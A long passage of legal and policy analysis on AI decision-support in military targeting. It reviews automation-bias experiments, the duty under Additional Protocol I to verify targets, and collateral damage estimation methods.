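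Expert panels have the same weakness. Mimran, a specialist in law and military technology, told SIGNAL Media that he has taken part in such deliberations in Israel. After a system locates a target, a team weighs the value of the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality. The team can reject the warehouse on many grounds, but it will discover the wholesaler only if a member examines the evidence behind the system's output. His account differs sharply from the 20-second checks that officers described to +972, though the two accounts may concern different kinds of target.

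*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for human control at target development, validation, engagement and post-strike assessment, with authority to override the software, as part of a wider scheme for lawful systems. That authority is necessary, but an officer who has seen only the system's account of the warehouse has no particular reason to use it.

### Four ways that checking fails

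Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if she accepts the software's label "ammunition store" even though the drone video shows men unloading sacks of flour. She makes an error of omission if there is a clinic next door and she doesn't look for it because the software raised no alert. The users at Central Command who expected Maven to flag outdated records risked errors of omission.

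Better software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to open the folder for the next one. Organisations can also build the habit into their procedures. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air-defence system's tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that established practice had favoured the automated settings.

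Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. If the screen gives an 80 per cent chance that a warehouse holds shells, an analyst who then finds contrary evidence may lower her estimate only to 70 per cent. Without the first figure, she would have put it at 40. The first answer can also narrow the choice of targets. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building when the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, and the commander then debates that building rather than the alternatives.

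Skill loss takes longer. Analysts who stop identifying vehicles from raw images may eventually be unable to tell a crane lorry from a launcher, and then they could not correct the classifier. Philosophers also worry that officers who leave hard moral decisions to software will lose the ability to make them, a concern that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* This loss of moral skill is plausible, but the case for it so far rests on argument and on analogy with other skills. Nobody seems to have measured it in targeting staff.

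Responsibility can become diffused even when nobody is mistaken about the software. An analyst may approve a doubtful warehouse because a lawyer will look at it, the lawyer may assume that the analyst has checked the facts, and the commander may see that two people have approved it. Software seems to add another check, and it gives people something to blame. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because sharing the decision lessens their guilt if it goes wrong. People also spread responsibility widely before AI. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a Sky documentary that staff routinely warned their seniors about target records that had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered this acceptable (recounted in Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian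 Law*).

### What people do with the advice

The most alarming results come from a task that looks very little like targeting. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for about two thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

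The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and the online group in 67 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent on their first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement was random.

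Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had only a glimpse to rely on and could not look again, they got no feedback, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so part of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Still, a commander who cannot see under the warehouse roof would also find it hard to contradict a confident adviser.

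Horowitz and Kahn compared AI with human advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it. But participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between the two answers, so switching was often the right thing to do.

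In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

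The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45 per cent is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them. That makes about 520 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. Its count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet sensibly kept it.

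*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, offers better evidence of distrust. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting AI-DSS. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa who ran the study with two colleagues, writes in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI-DSS, and that giving them more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026) adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no automation bias, and warns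 that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the situation of an officer who approves targets, and it is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they check the machine's work, because an officer can approve fewer AI targets out of general suspicion without examining any of them more closely. The participants may also have trusted the human intelligence officers too much.

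Dobos and colleagues found no deference either when they tested 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. The trainees watched short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and clicked to shoot if they identified hostile intent. Some films had labels in the style of vision software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. Correct labels could have improved those decisions, because in one set of films the trainees were right much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. But the sample was small, and the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, as a strike crew watching a man on a road can, but a validator working from a target folder can't.

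The order of events also differs from targeting. In the tests by Holbrook's and Kahn's teams, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so any anchoring would have been to their own judgement. On Maven, the yellow box is often on the image before the analyst looks at it, so these tests may underestimate how far staff defer in practice. The tests also lasted minutes, and could not reproduce weeks of approving recommendations under superiors who count targets. Most of the military participants outside Israel were students. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) did survey officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but about their trust in AI for strategic decisions, and officers who express caution in a questionnaire may still skip the check on a night shift.

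### From judgement to ratification

Woodcock and Dorsey put more weight on how the work is organized than on individual psychology. They argue that an AI-DSS multiplies the decisions people must make, shortens the time for each, and presents its output through one smooth interface that hides where the data came from. Operators remain in the process but increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. Nadibaidze and colleagues have a related objection to the term "decision support", which they say assumes that the software strengthens the human role.

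Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend "friction", the pauses in which people can verify, doubt and consider the law. Before Maven, staff moved detections between systems by hand. Someone who typed the warehouse's grid reference into a second database had a chance to notice that the database listed a wholesaler there, though the work was tedious and no doubt people sometimes copied a coordinate wrongly.

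The argument explains how a commander could sincerely believe that he had made a decision when he had only confirmed one. Woodcock and Dorsey draw on reporting and legal analysis and do not measure what operators do, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Minab supports their argument only in part, because human reviewers there had missed the wrong label for years without being rushed. The Israeli experiments do not refute it, because someone who is suspicious of AI in a single simulated strike could still routinely approve the two-hundredth real one, particularly if the earlier ones appeared to go well.

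An armed force could use its own records to answer much of the question of whether officers check the machine's work. The platform could log whether an officer opened any source material before approving a target, and how often officers rejected one. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, because officers might be approving everything without checking, or the recommendations might be good.

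### The case for letting the machine help

People missed things before they had AI to rely on, partly because they were overloaded. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day US Air Force exercise that year in which software developed under the Maven Smart System gave dynamic targeting teams recommendations in real time, partly to "reduce cognitive load". An analyst who no longer has to search six databases for a target has more attention left for unusual details about it, if her superiors let her use the time that way.

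Ignoring a machine can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own, which was wrong.

In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" on the robot's advice than the reverse. If officers behave the same way, they may accept software's warnings against a target more readily than its recommendations to attack one, so AI might help most by providing such warnings. A false warning would delay the attacker or lose them a lawful target, while a correct one could save a school. The danger is that staff begin to treat the absence of a warning as clearance, which is again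 an error of omission.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most common advice is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced their overtrust in AI. They suggest giving people time to deliberate before showing them the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. But participants in their own experiments answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. No group saw the robot's answer first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat. For the warehouse, the analyst's first judgement will be more useful if she bases it on the original records and writes down her reasons.

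Warnings about uncertainty have had mixed results. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The matched public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust among the cadets. However, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label the cadets responded to had no connection with accuracy. An accurate reliability figure could help such officers, but they could be misled more than the public by an inflated one. A general statement about testing is also much less specific than a marker beside the warehouse showing that its entry is five years old.

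Explanations increase trust, which is useful only when the recommendation is correct. In the Israeli study, explanatory features reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. To show that these features improve decisions, researchers would need to find that officers approve more correct recommendations and fewer wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. "Truck traffic matches a depot" is a simplistic explanation. Links to the video and the business register would let the analyst find the mistake.

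Training probably helps, but the West Point comparison cannot show how much. The cadets differed from the public in how they were selected, their military experience and their skill at the task. They also took the test three years later and volunteered in return for a small course credit. Once the researchers accounted for the other differences, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI switched most often, which is another reason for caution about short introductory courses. Practice at finding errors in real target folders may do more good than lectures on how neural networks work.

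Supervisors could measure vigilance directly by planting a known mistake among the day's recommendations, such as a school under an old military label, and counting how many staff caught it before a safeguard removed it from the list. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Occasional planted errors might also keep staff alert, given the finding that constantly accurate automation makes people less vigilant. Nobody appears to have published such a test with targeting staff. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise anomalies in a system's behaviour, and credits the IDF with procedures that promote critical use. Planted errors could test whether those procedures have that effect. It would be safest to start with exercises, because in a real operation a planted target that got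 past both the staff and the safeguard could lead to a strike.

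## When has an attacker done enough to verify a recommended target?

The main rule on how much an attacker must verify is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I (AP I). It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to confirm that the people or objects they intend to attack are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects, that no special protection covers them, and that nothing else in the treaty prohibits the attack.

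A commander who approves a strike clearly decides upon it, and the staff plan it when they build the target folder and choose the weapon. It is less clear whether the clause covers an officer who sets the score above which a person joins a list of suspects, or an engineer who chose a year earlier what the software would look for. The officer is arguably planning attacks, because everyone above that score becomes a candidate for attack. An engineer who trains a truck detector for general use is not planning any particular attack. Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982 with a reservation that limited these duties to commanders of a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the reservation in 2005.

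This uncertainty matters less than it might, because whoever decides on an attack is also responsible for the information behind it. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes guidance from a 1987 commentary on the treaty by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL. Under this guidance, commanders who have no personal knowledge of the target remain responsible, must call for more information even if they have only slight doubt, and must seriously check the information's accuracy when evaluating it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal similarly wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. Neither text is binding, but lawyers often rely on both.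 If some of the intelligence comes from a rating program, evaluating it has to include finding out how often the program is wrong. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) likewise argues that commanders must assess both the AI system and the target.

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, which is less than everything possible. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) interprets this as a weighing test. A check is feasible if its humanitarian benefit, chiefly the civilians it would save, outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, staff time or fighters who escape. The usual definition only requires attackers to consider both humanitarian and military factors, so the weighing test is Wolf's interpretation.

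Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that technology can raise the standard an attacker has to meet when it makes extra precautions feasible. They cite a Pentagon report that new software, including an addition to Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. The figure does not measure accuracy, but an army that advertises such a quick check will struggle to argue that it had no time to run it.

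### One man and five stages

Wolf divides the use of an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) into stages and shows how a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. His examples are Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as +972 described them, but he takes no position on whether Israel used them that way.

Karim is a hypothetical electrician in a town governed by an armed group. The group's civil administration pays him to maintain the power lines, and he has no part in the armed wing. He repairs phones in the evenings and uses whichever one works. His family has moved three times since the fighting began. He also belongs to a WhatsApp group of 60 people who share a generator, and one member is a fighter. Software that rates everyone in the town gives Karim 88 out of 100, and the army treats anyone above 80 as a potential target.

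Before any software runs, the army decides which classes of people it may lawfully attack, a step that Wolf calls legal qualification. If it decides that everyone on the group's payroll is a lawful target, Karim may die even if every later step works perfectly. Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed wing are lawful targets. The ICRC holds that forces may attack only members with a continuous combat function. The United States and many commentators, including Schmitt and Schauss (2019) in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, hold that forces may attack any member. An armed wing's cook would be a civilian under the ICRC's view and a lawful target under the American one, while Karim is a civilian under both. Wolf found no indication that Lavender or any other AI-DSS performed legal qualification in Gaza, so any error at this step would probably be human.

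The army then chooses a method for separating targets from everyone else. Analysts could build a file on each suspect, or software could propose names for them to confirm. An analyst working slowly would probably find out about Karim's job, but software without payroll records could not. Wolf stresses that AI is not inherently less accurate than people, so an army has to compare its methods to know which endangers civilians more.

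It also has to choose which features the method uses to recognise a member of the group. If frequent changes of phone are among them, Karim's evening job counts as evidence that he is a member.

During classification, the software applies the features and a person confirms or rejects the result. A malfunction can cause errors that do not come from the features. For example, the software might attach another man's calls to Karim's record, and the reviewer might not notice that the calls were made from a town Karim has never visited.

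Finally, the army has to identify and locate the person it has listed. Suppose it never lists Karim but correctly lists Yusuf, a fighter who lives downstairs, and tracks him by his phone. Yusuf then sells the phone to Karim. When Karim carries it home, the software shows that Yusuf has arrived, and the army bombs Karim.

In conventional targeting, forces usually need either classification or identification, but not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform does not need to know his name, and a team hunting a named commander only has to establish that the man in view is that commander. An army that picks names from a database and finds the people later has to do both, and can make a mistake in either.

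Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a precaution could make a mistaken attack on civilians less likely. A critic could argue that it covers only a target's legal status, since most textbook examples concern questions such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, but then bombs from so high up to protect its pilots that they hit similar civilian factories. If the duty covered only the factory's legal status, careless identification could lawfully undo the earlier care. The wording supports him, because attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked", and an army that bombs the wrong factory has not verified the one it attacked. Lawyers also treat the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a problem of verification, although US planners had mistaken the embassy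 for another building and never thought that it was a lawful target.

### Features that make someone a target, and features that only suggest it

Some features that software uses to classify a person are the same facts that make him a lawful target. Wolf gives the example of someone who is a lawful target because he is transporting munitions for an armed group. If software classifies him as a target because it detects that he is doing so, it relies on the right feature, though the detection may still be wrong.

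Other features are proxies, which only correlate with the legally relevant fact. For example, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is good evidence that they do. Armies have always relied on proxies, so using them in software is not unlawful in itself. Uniforms work well as a proxy where both sides make their soldiers wear them and nobody else wears them.

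Fighters who hide among civilians display no such sign, so engineers combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten chosen features has a 90 per cent chance of being a target. For someone who shows nine, the chance might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing.

Karim's score comes from proxies of this kind. He would keep his protection as a civilian however often he changed phones, moved and shared a generator with fighters. The combination may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because proxies strengthen one another most when they have different innocent explanations. In Karim's town, the war explains several at once, since displaced families move, lose phones and share generators with strangers.

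### How certain must the attacker be?

Article 57 governs how much an attacker must do to verify a target, while Articles 50(1) and 52(3) apply when doubt remains. An army may do everything feasible to investigate Karim, still seriously doubt that he is a lawful target, and therefore be obliged not to attack him.

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must similarly presume that homes, schools, places of worship and other normally civilian objects are not in military use. The Minab school is the kind of building that Article 52(3) covers, but the presumption gives little practical protection if staff see only an old military label and have no doubt. The warehouse is a less obvious case because not every warehouse is normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Schmitt and Schauss think that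 doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that are not normally civilian.

Read literally, these articles would prohibit an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because it conflicts with how states have long fought. They accept that doubt rules out an attack at some point, but they don't name a threshold because they think the answer depends on the whole situation. The treaty's drafters did not name one either. Some delegates wanted a sharper presumption that soldiers would understand more easily, while others defended the draft.

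The US position moved closer to the treaty when the Pentagon added a presumption of protection to its manual in 2023, but the manual's test still seems easier to satisfy. The presumption gives way once the available information indicates otherwise, and a score of 88 arguably indicates that Karim is a fighter, although it plainly leaves room for doubt. *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, states that Article 50(1) binds parties to AP I but does not appear to be customary law. If that is right, Article 50(1) does not bind the United States or Israel. The paper also points out that doubt is harder to overcome when the identification technology is less reliable.

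Lawyers describe the required certainty in several ways. The ICRC blog post *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Targeting Support* (2024) treats "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate as a necessary precaution in any attack. Others, including Schmitt, ask for reasonable grounds to believe it, which sounds less demanding. An officer could have reasonable grounds to believe that Karim is a fighter and still be far from certain. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, which Voss quotes, attackers need less certainty than a criminal trial requires, but as much as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

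This last version is the most useful for AI-generated lists because it ties the required certainty to the attacker's opportunity to check. An army that has known Karim's address for a month can become very certain about him.

### Can a score be enough?

No treaty sets a percentage, so a score cannot meet or fail these standards by itself. Suppose tests have shown that nine in ten people who score about 88 are fighters. That gives an officer a real reason to suspect Karim, but the figure describes everyone with a similar score and reflects only the facts that the software used. In another of Wolf's examples, a person's features give a 90 per cent chance of being a target, but the chance falls to 0.1 per cent once the person is known to be a woman. Karim's payroll record could change the estimate by a similar amount. An officer who could look it up in five minutes but doesn't cannot use the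 score as an excuse.

High overall accuracy can also hide frequent mistakes about one kind of person or object. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a weapon that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a district with ten armoured vehicles and fifty school buses, it would attack about ten armoured vehicles and five school buses. Trumbull argues that the law requires a reasonable assessment in good faith, not certainty, and that commanders can reduce this risk by using the weapon at night and keeping it away from schools. An army that uses software to rate people has to find out which civilians the software confuses with fighters before it can take similar steps.

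A score carries more weight if it measures the legally relevant fact directly and there is little time to look further. Reliable software that recognises a rocket launcher about to fire has detected what makes the launcher a target, and people may die if the attacker waits for more evidence. Karim's score carries less weight. It measures his phone habits, and the attacker has time to look further because Karim will still be at home tomorrow.

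*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes a tension between the open standards of targeting law, such as what a reasonable commander would do, and software's need for exact parameters. Vestner expects the use of AI to make parts of the law more objective. An army that sets a threshold score of 80 defines numerically how much doubt is too much, which the treaty's drafters never did. One advantage of such a threshold is that an inspector can measure how many civilians score above it, a test that can't be run on an officer's instinct.

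### What counts as independent corroboration?

Voss, a US Air Force intelligence officer, recommends combining different types of intelligence because each has its own weaknesses. A photograph records one moment and does not show the inside of a building. An intercepted call reveals what the speaker believes, which may be untrue. Informants vary in credibility, and the enemy can plant false stories online. If a blurry image seems to show a military radar, electronic emissions from the same coordinates make it much more likely that a radar is there, since whatever blurred the image would not produce a radar signal.

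Records are not independent if they share a source. The army may hold separate entries for Karim's changes of phone, his WhatsApp group and his moves, but have derived all of them from phone data. An analyst who confirms from the logs that he changed phones has checked the software's input but learned almost nothing about whether he fights.

Wolf draws a related distinction between two kinds of human check. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the data that the software used and asks whether the result seems right. In the second kind, the reviewer checks the target against a feature that the software did not use. The reported check that Lavender's targets were men was a weak check of the second kind. The table compares possible checks on an imaginary list of 90 fighters and 10 civilians, using invented pass rates.

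| Check | Fighters who pass | Civilians who pass | Share of approved people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The voice is male | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| The phone data looks right | 88 | 8 | 92% |
| Separate evidence of a military role | 75 | 1 | 99% |

The last check would also clear 15 real fighters, and Wolf would weigh that military disadvantage against the nine civilians the check spares. For Karim, separate evidence might be video of him carrying a weapon or a call in which a commander gives him orders. Voss also advises decision-makers to ask what else could explain an assessment and what intelligence could disprove it. Following that advice, the analyst should check who employs Karim as well as whether he carries a weapon.

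According to Michael Schmitt, US practice sometimes requires several independent sources before staff identify something as a potential military objective. He adds in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the corresponding Israeli procedure is not public.

US procedures also called for checks that might have saved the Minab school. Völkerrechtsblog, citing the *New York Times*, reports that when a Defense Intelligence Agency record is out of date, officers are expected to consult data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Woodcock and Dorsey recount a former analyst's testimony that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. These rules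 are good evidence that the Pentagon thought such checks were practicable, but breaking them does not prove a breach of Article 57, because armed forces may hold themselves to more than the law requires.

### Can later checks cure an early error?

Israel has told its critics that the software only starts the process. According to Schmitt's summary of an explanation the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published in June 2024, an analyst assesses each suggestion from the Gospel against a written procedure based on the legal definition of a military objective, and at least one more senior intelligence officer reviews the result. A planning cell that includes legal advisers then decides whether and how to attack. Schmitt understands that much the same process follows the use of Lavender. Wolf writes that Israel and others argue that staff verify these targets just as they would without AI.

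If that is what happens, an unreliable first suggestion does not make a strike unlawful. Armies have always followed up tips from informants who are often wrong. But staff at later stages can correct an error only if they re-examine the point the software got wrong, and the planning cell would normally accept the intelligence staff's conclusion that Karim is a fighter. If the army has defined lawful targets too broadly, even a careful reviewer will apply the wrong definition. Staff are also unlikely to be able to check each target as thoroughly as before if the number of targets has multiplied without a matching increase in analysts.

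Schmitt largely accepts the Israeli description and concludes that neither system is inherently unlawful. He argues that they can help attackers verify targets by gathering intelligence that an overloaded analyst would miss and updating it faster than people can. He suggests that failing to use them might sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Shoker and Dorsey are far more critical of the technology, but their argument that better tools can raise the standard also supports this view. Schmitt objects that critics of the 20-second checks have isolated one step from a longer process, and that some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take very little time to verify.

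Schmitt acknowledges that these benefits depend on good data. At Minab, a modern platform passed on a label that was about a decade out of date. Schmitt's account of Lavender also relies on the IDF's disputed description of it as a database with no predictive function. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli officers used either system.

Dorsey and Bo argue that speed, system error and cognitive bias undermine precautions, and that the danger is greatest when they act together. Wolf's term "detection rate", the rate at which reviewers catch the software's mistakes, helps to explain why:

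wrong targets approved = wrong targets recommended × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the software recommends 100 people a day and ten are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, they approve two wrong targets a day. Now suppose it recommends 1,000 people a day with the same accuracy, and hurried reviewers who have come to trust it catch only 20 per cent of the errors. They approve 80 wrong targets a day, forty times as many. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real detection rate, but they show why an army cannot assume that software tested in a laboratory and reviewers tested on a quiet day will work together in a war.

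Schmitt and his critics disagree mostly about what Israeli officers did. He calls reports that staff accepted outputs without further assessment "especially troubling". If the officers' accounts to +972 are accurate, the army did not do everything feasible to verify the low-ranking suspects it bombed at home. Listening for a male voice is not a serious attempt to find out whether a man is a fighter, and if the army could wait for him to come home, it usually had time to investigate further. If the IDF's account is accurate, its process could satisfy the duty to verify, provided that analysts had the time and evidence to reject bad suggestions.

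### Precautions that do not depend on the operator

Most writing on verification focuses on the person who approves the target. Wolf's main contribution is a set of precautions that would protect civilians even if that person were tired, rushed or too trusting. He argues that an army must take them whenever feasible.

The most basic precaution is to measure, before using a system, how often its chosen features lead it to list civilians. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether other precautions are worth taking. Suppose engineers could halve the errors with a more complex set of features, but this would delay the system by a month. If 20 of every 100 names on the list are wrong, the change would spare one in ten of the people listed, but if only one in 100 is wrong, it would spare one in 200. The law could require the month's delay in the first case and not in the second. Wolf thinks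 that using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the share of wrong names is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors.

An army should measure both this figure and the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags. Wolf calls each of them "the rate of false positives".

Testing can also reveal bias in the training data. In one of Wolf's examples, engineers train software on data from an area where most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software learns to treat the fighters' ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter. If the army uses it in an area where civilians share that ethnicity, it will flag far too many of them. A reviewer who sees one name at a time may never notice the pattern, but a test in the new area would reveal it.

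As further precautions, an army can raise the threshold, use sharper images or give the software more computing time. To find a listed person, it can require a match with his face as well as his phone, which would probably have distinguished Yusuf from Karim. Each of these precautions has a military disadvantage. A stricter match, for example, misses more of the people whom the army may lawfully attack.

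Shoker and Dorsey would go further and test the model together with its data, screens, operators, chain of command and working pace. They point out that leading AI companies' safety tests before selling a language model do not cover international law or military decision support. They also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Article 57 does not clearly require such proof, but a state that has never measured its system's errors will struggle to show that it did everything feasible to verify the targets.

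The choice of test subjects matters as much as their number. A sample from the whole town might show the software is wrong about very few civilians, because most of them still live at their old address and use their old phone. Testing the software separately on displaced families would show how often it mistakes people like Karim for fighters.

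## Can software judge whether civilian harm is excessive?

Even if a warehouse holds artillery shells, the law may forbid an army to bomb it because people live across the road. To apply the proportionality rule, planners have to forecast the civilian harm, and the commander then has to decide whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The forecast is partly empirical. If planners regularly predict three deaths and investigators find ten, the forecasting method is wrong. The commander's decision is a value judgement, so counting the deaths and destroyed guns afterwards cannot prove it was right.

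### Forecasting the harm

The most detailed public guide to collateral damage estimation is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Pentagon has since replaced it, most recently in July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still sets out the same five levels. Military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also use this course.

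An analyst first confirms what the target is and marks its outline on an image. Reference tables give an effects radius for each weapon, which combines the reach of its blast or fragments with its likely aiming error. If no civilian building or gathering place is within the radius, the analyst records a "low" estimate and stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where planners restrict the weapon more tightly to reduce the radius.

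| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether civilian objects lie within a radius that covers all conventional weapons |
| 2 | The same, for precision-guided weapons in general |
| 3 | The same, for a particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | Whether the blast would damage nearby buildings if the bomb exploded underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties to expect |

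A low estimate does not mean that nobody will be hurt. At the first three levels, it means that an unprotected person standing outside the radius has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors. Only at level 5 does anyone estimate a number of people, using this formula for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

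The population density comes from a table maintained by each regional command, which lists separate daytime and nighttime figures for homes, schools, hospitals and so on. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

Suppose a block of flats across the road from the warehouse has 20,000 square feet of floor, half of it within the radius. The table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night. If the block reaches only into the outer half of the radius, the estimate is 2.5 casualties by day, which the analyst rounds up to 3, and 10 by night. If one corner reaches into the inner half, the estimates rise to 10 and 40. Moving the aim point a few metres can therefore change the estimate fourfold.

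Some parts of the method, such as rounding and the use of maximum densities, raise the estimate, while others lower it. Analysts leave out people walking or driving past unless they have precise information about them, and they assume that the weapon works as designed. They also exclude secondary explosions, which at a warehouse full of shells could kill more people than the bomb. Specialists can add estimates for chemical plumes or floods, but the worksheet has no line for patients who die a week later because the strike cut off a clinic's electricity. In dynamic targeting, aircrew or forward observers may make the estimate themselves and report it by voice, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a degraded mode".

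All of this depends on knowing what the target is. According to a footnote in the same instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The strike on the Minab school was a later example.

A strike in west Mosul in March 2017 combined several of these problems. US forces bombed a building to kill two snipers on the second floor. Defense Daily reports that, according to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

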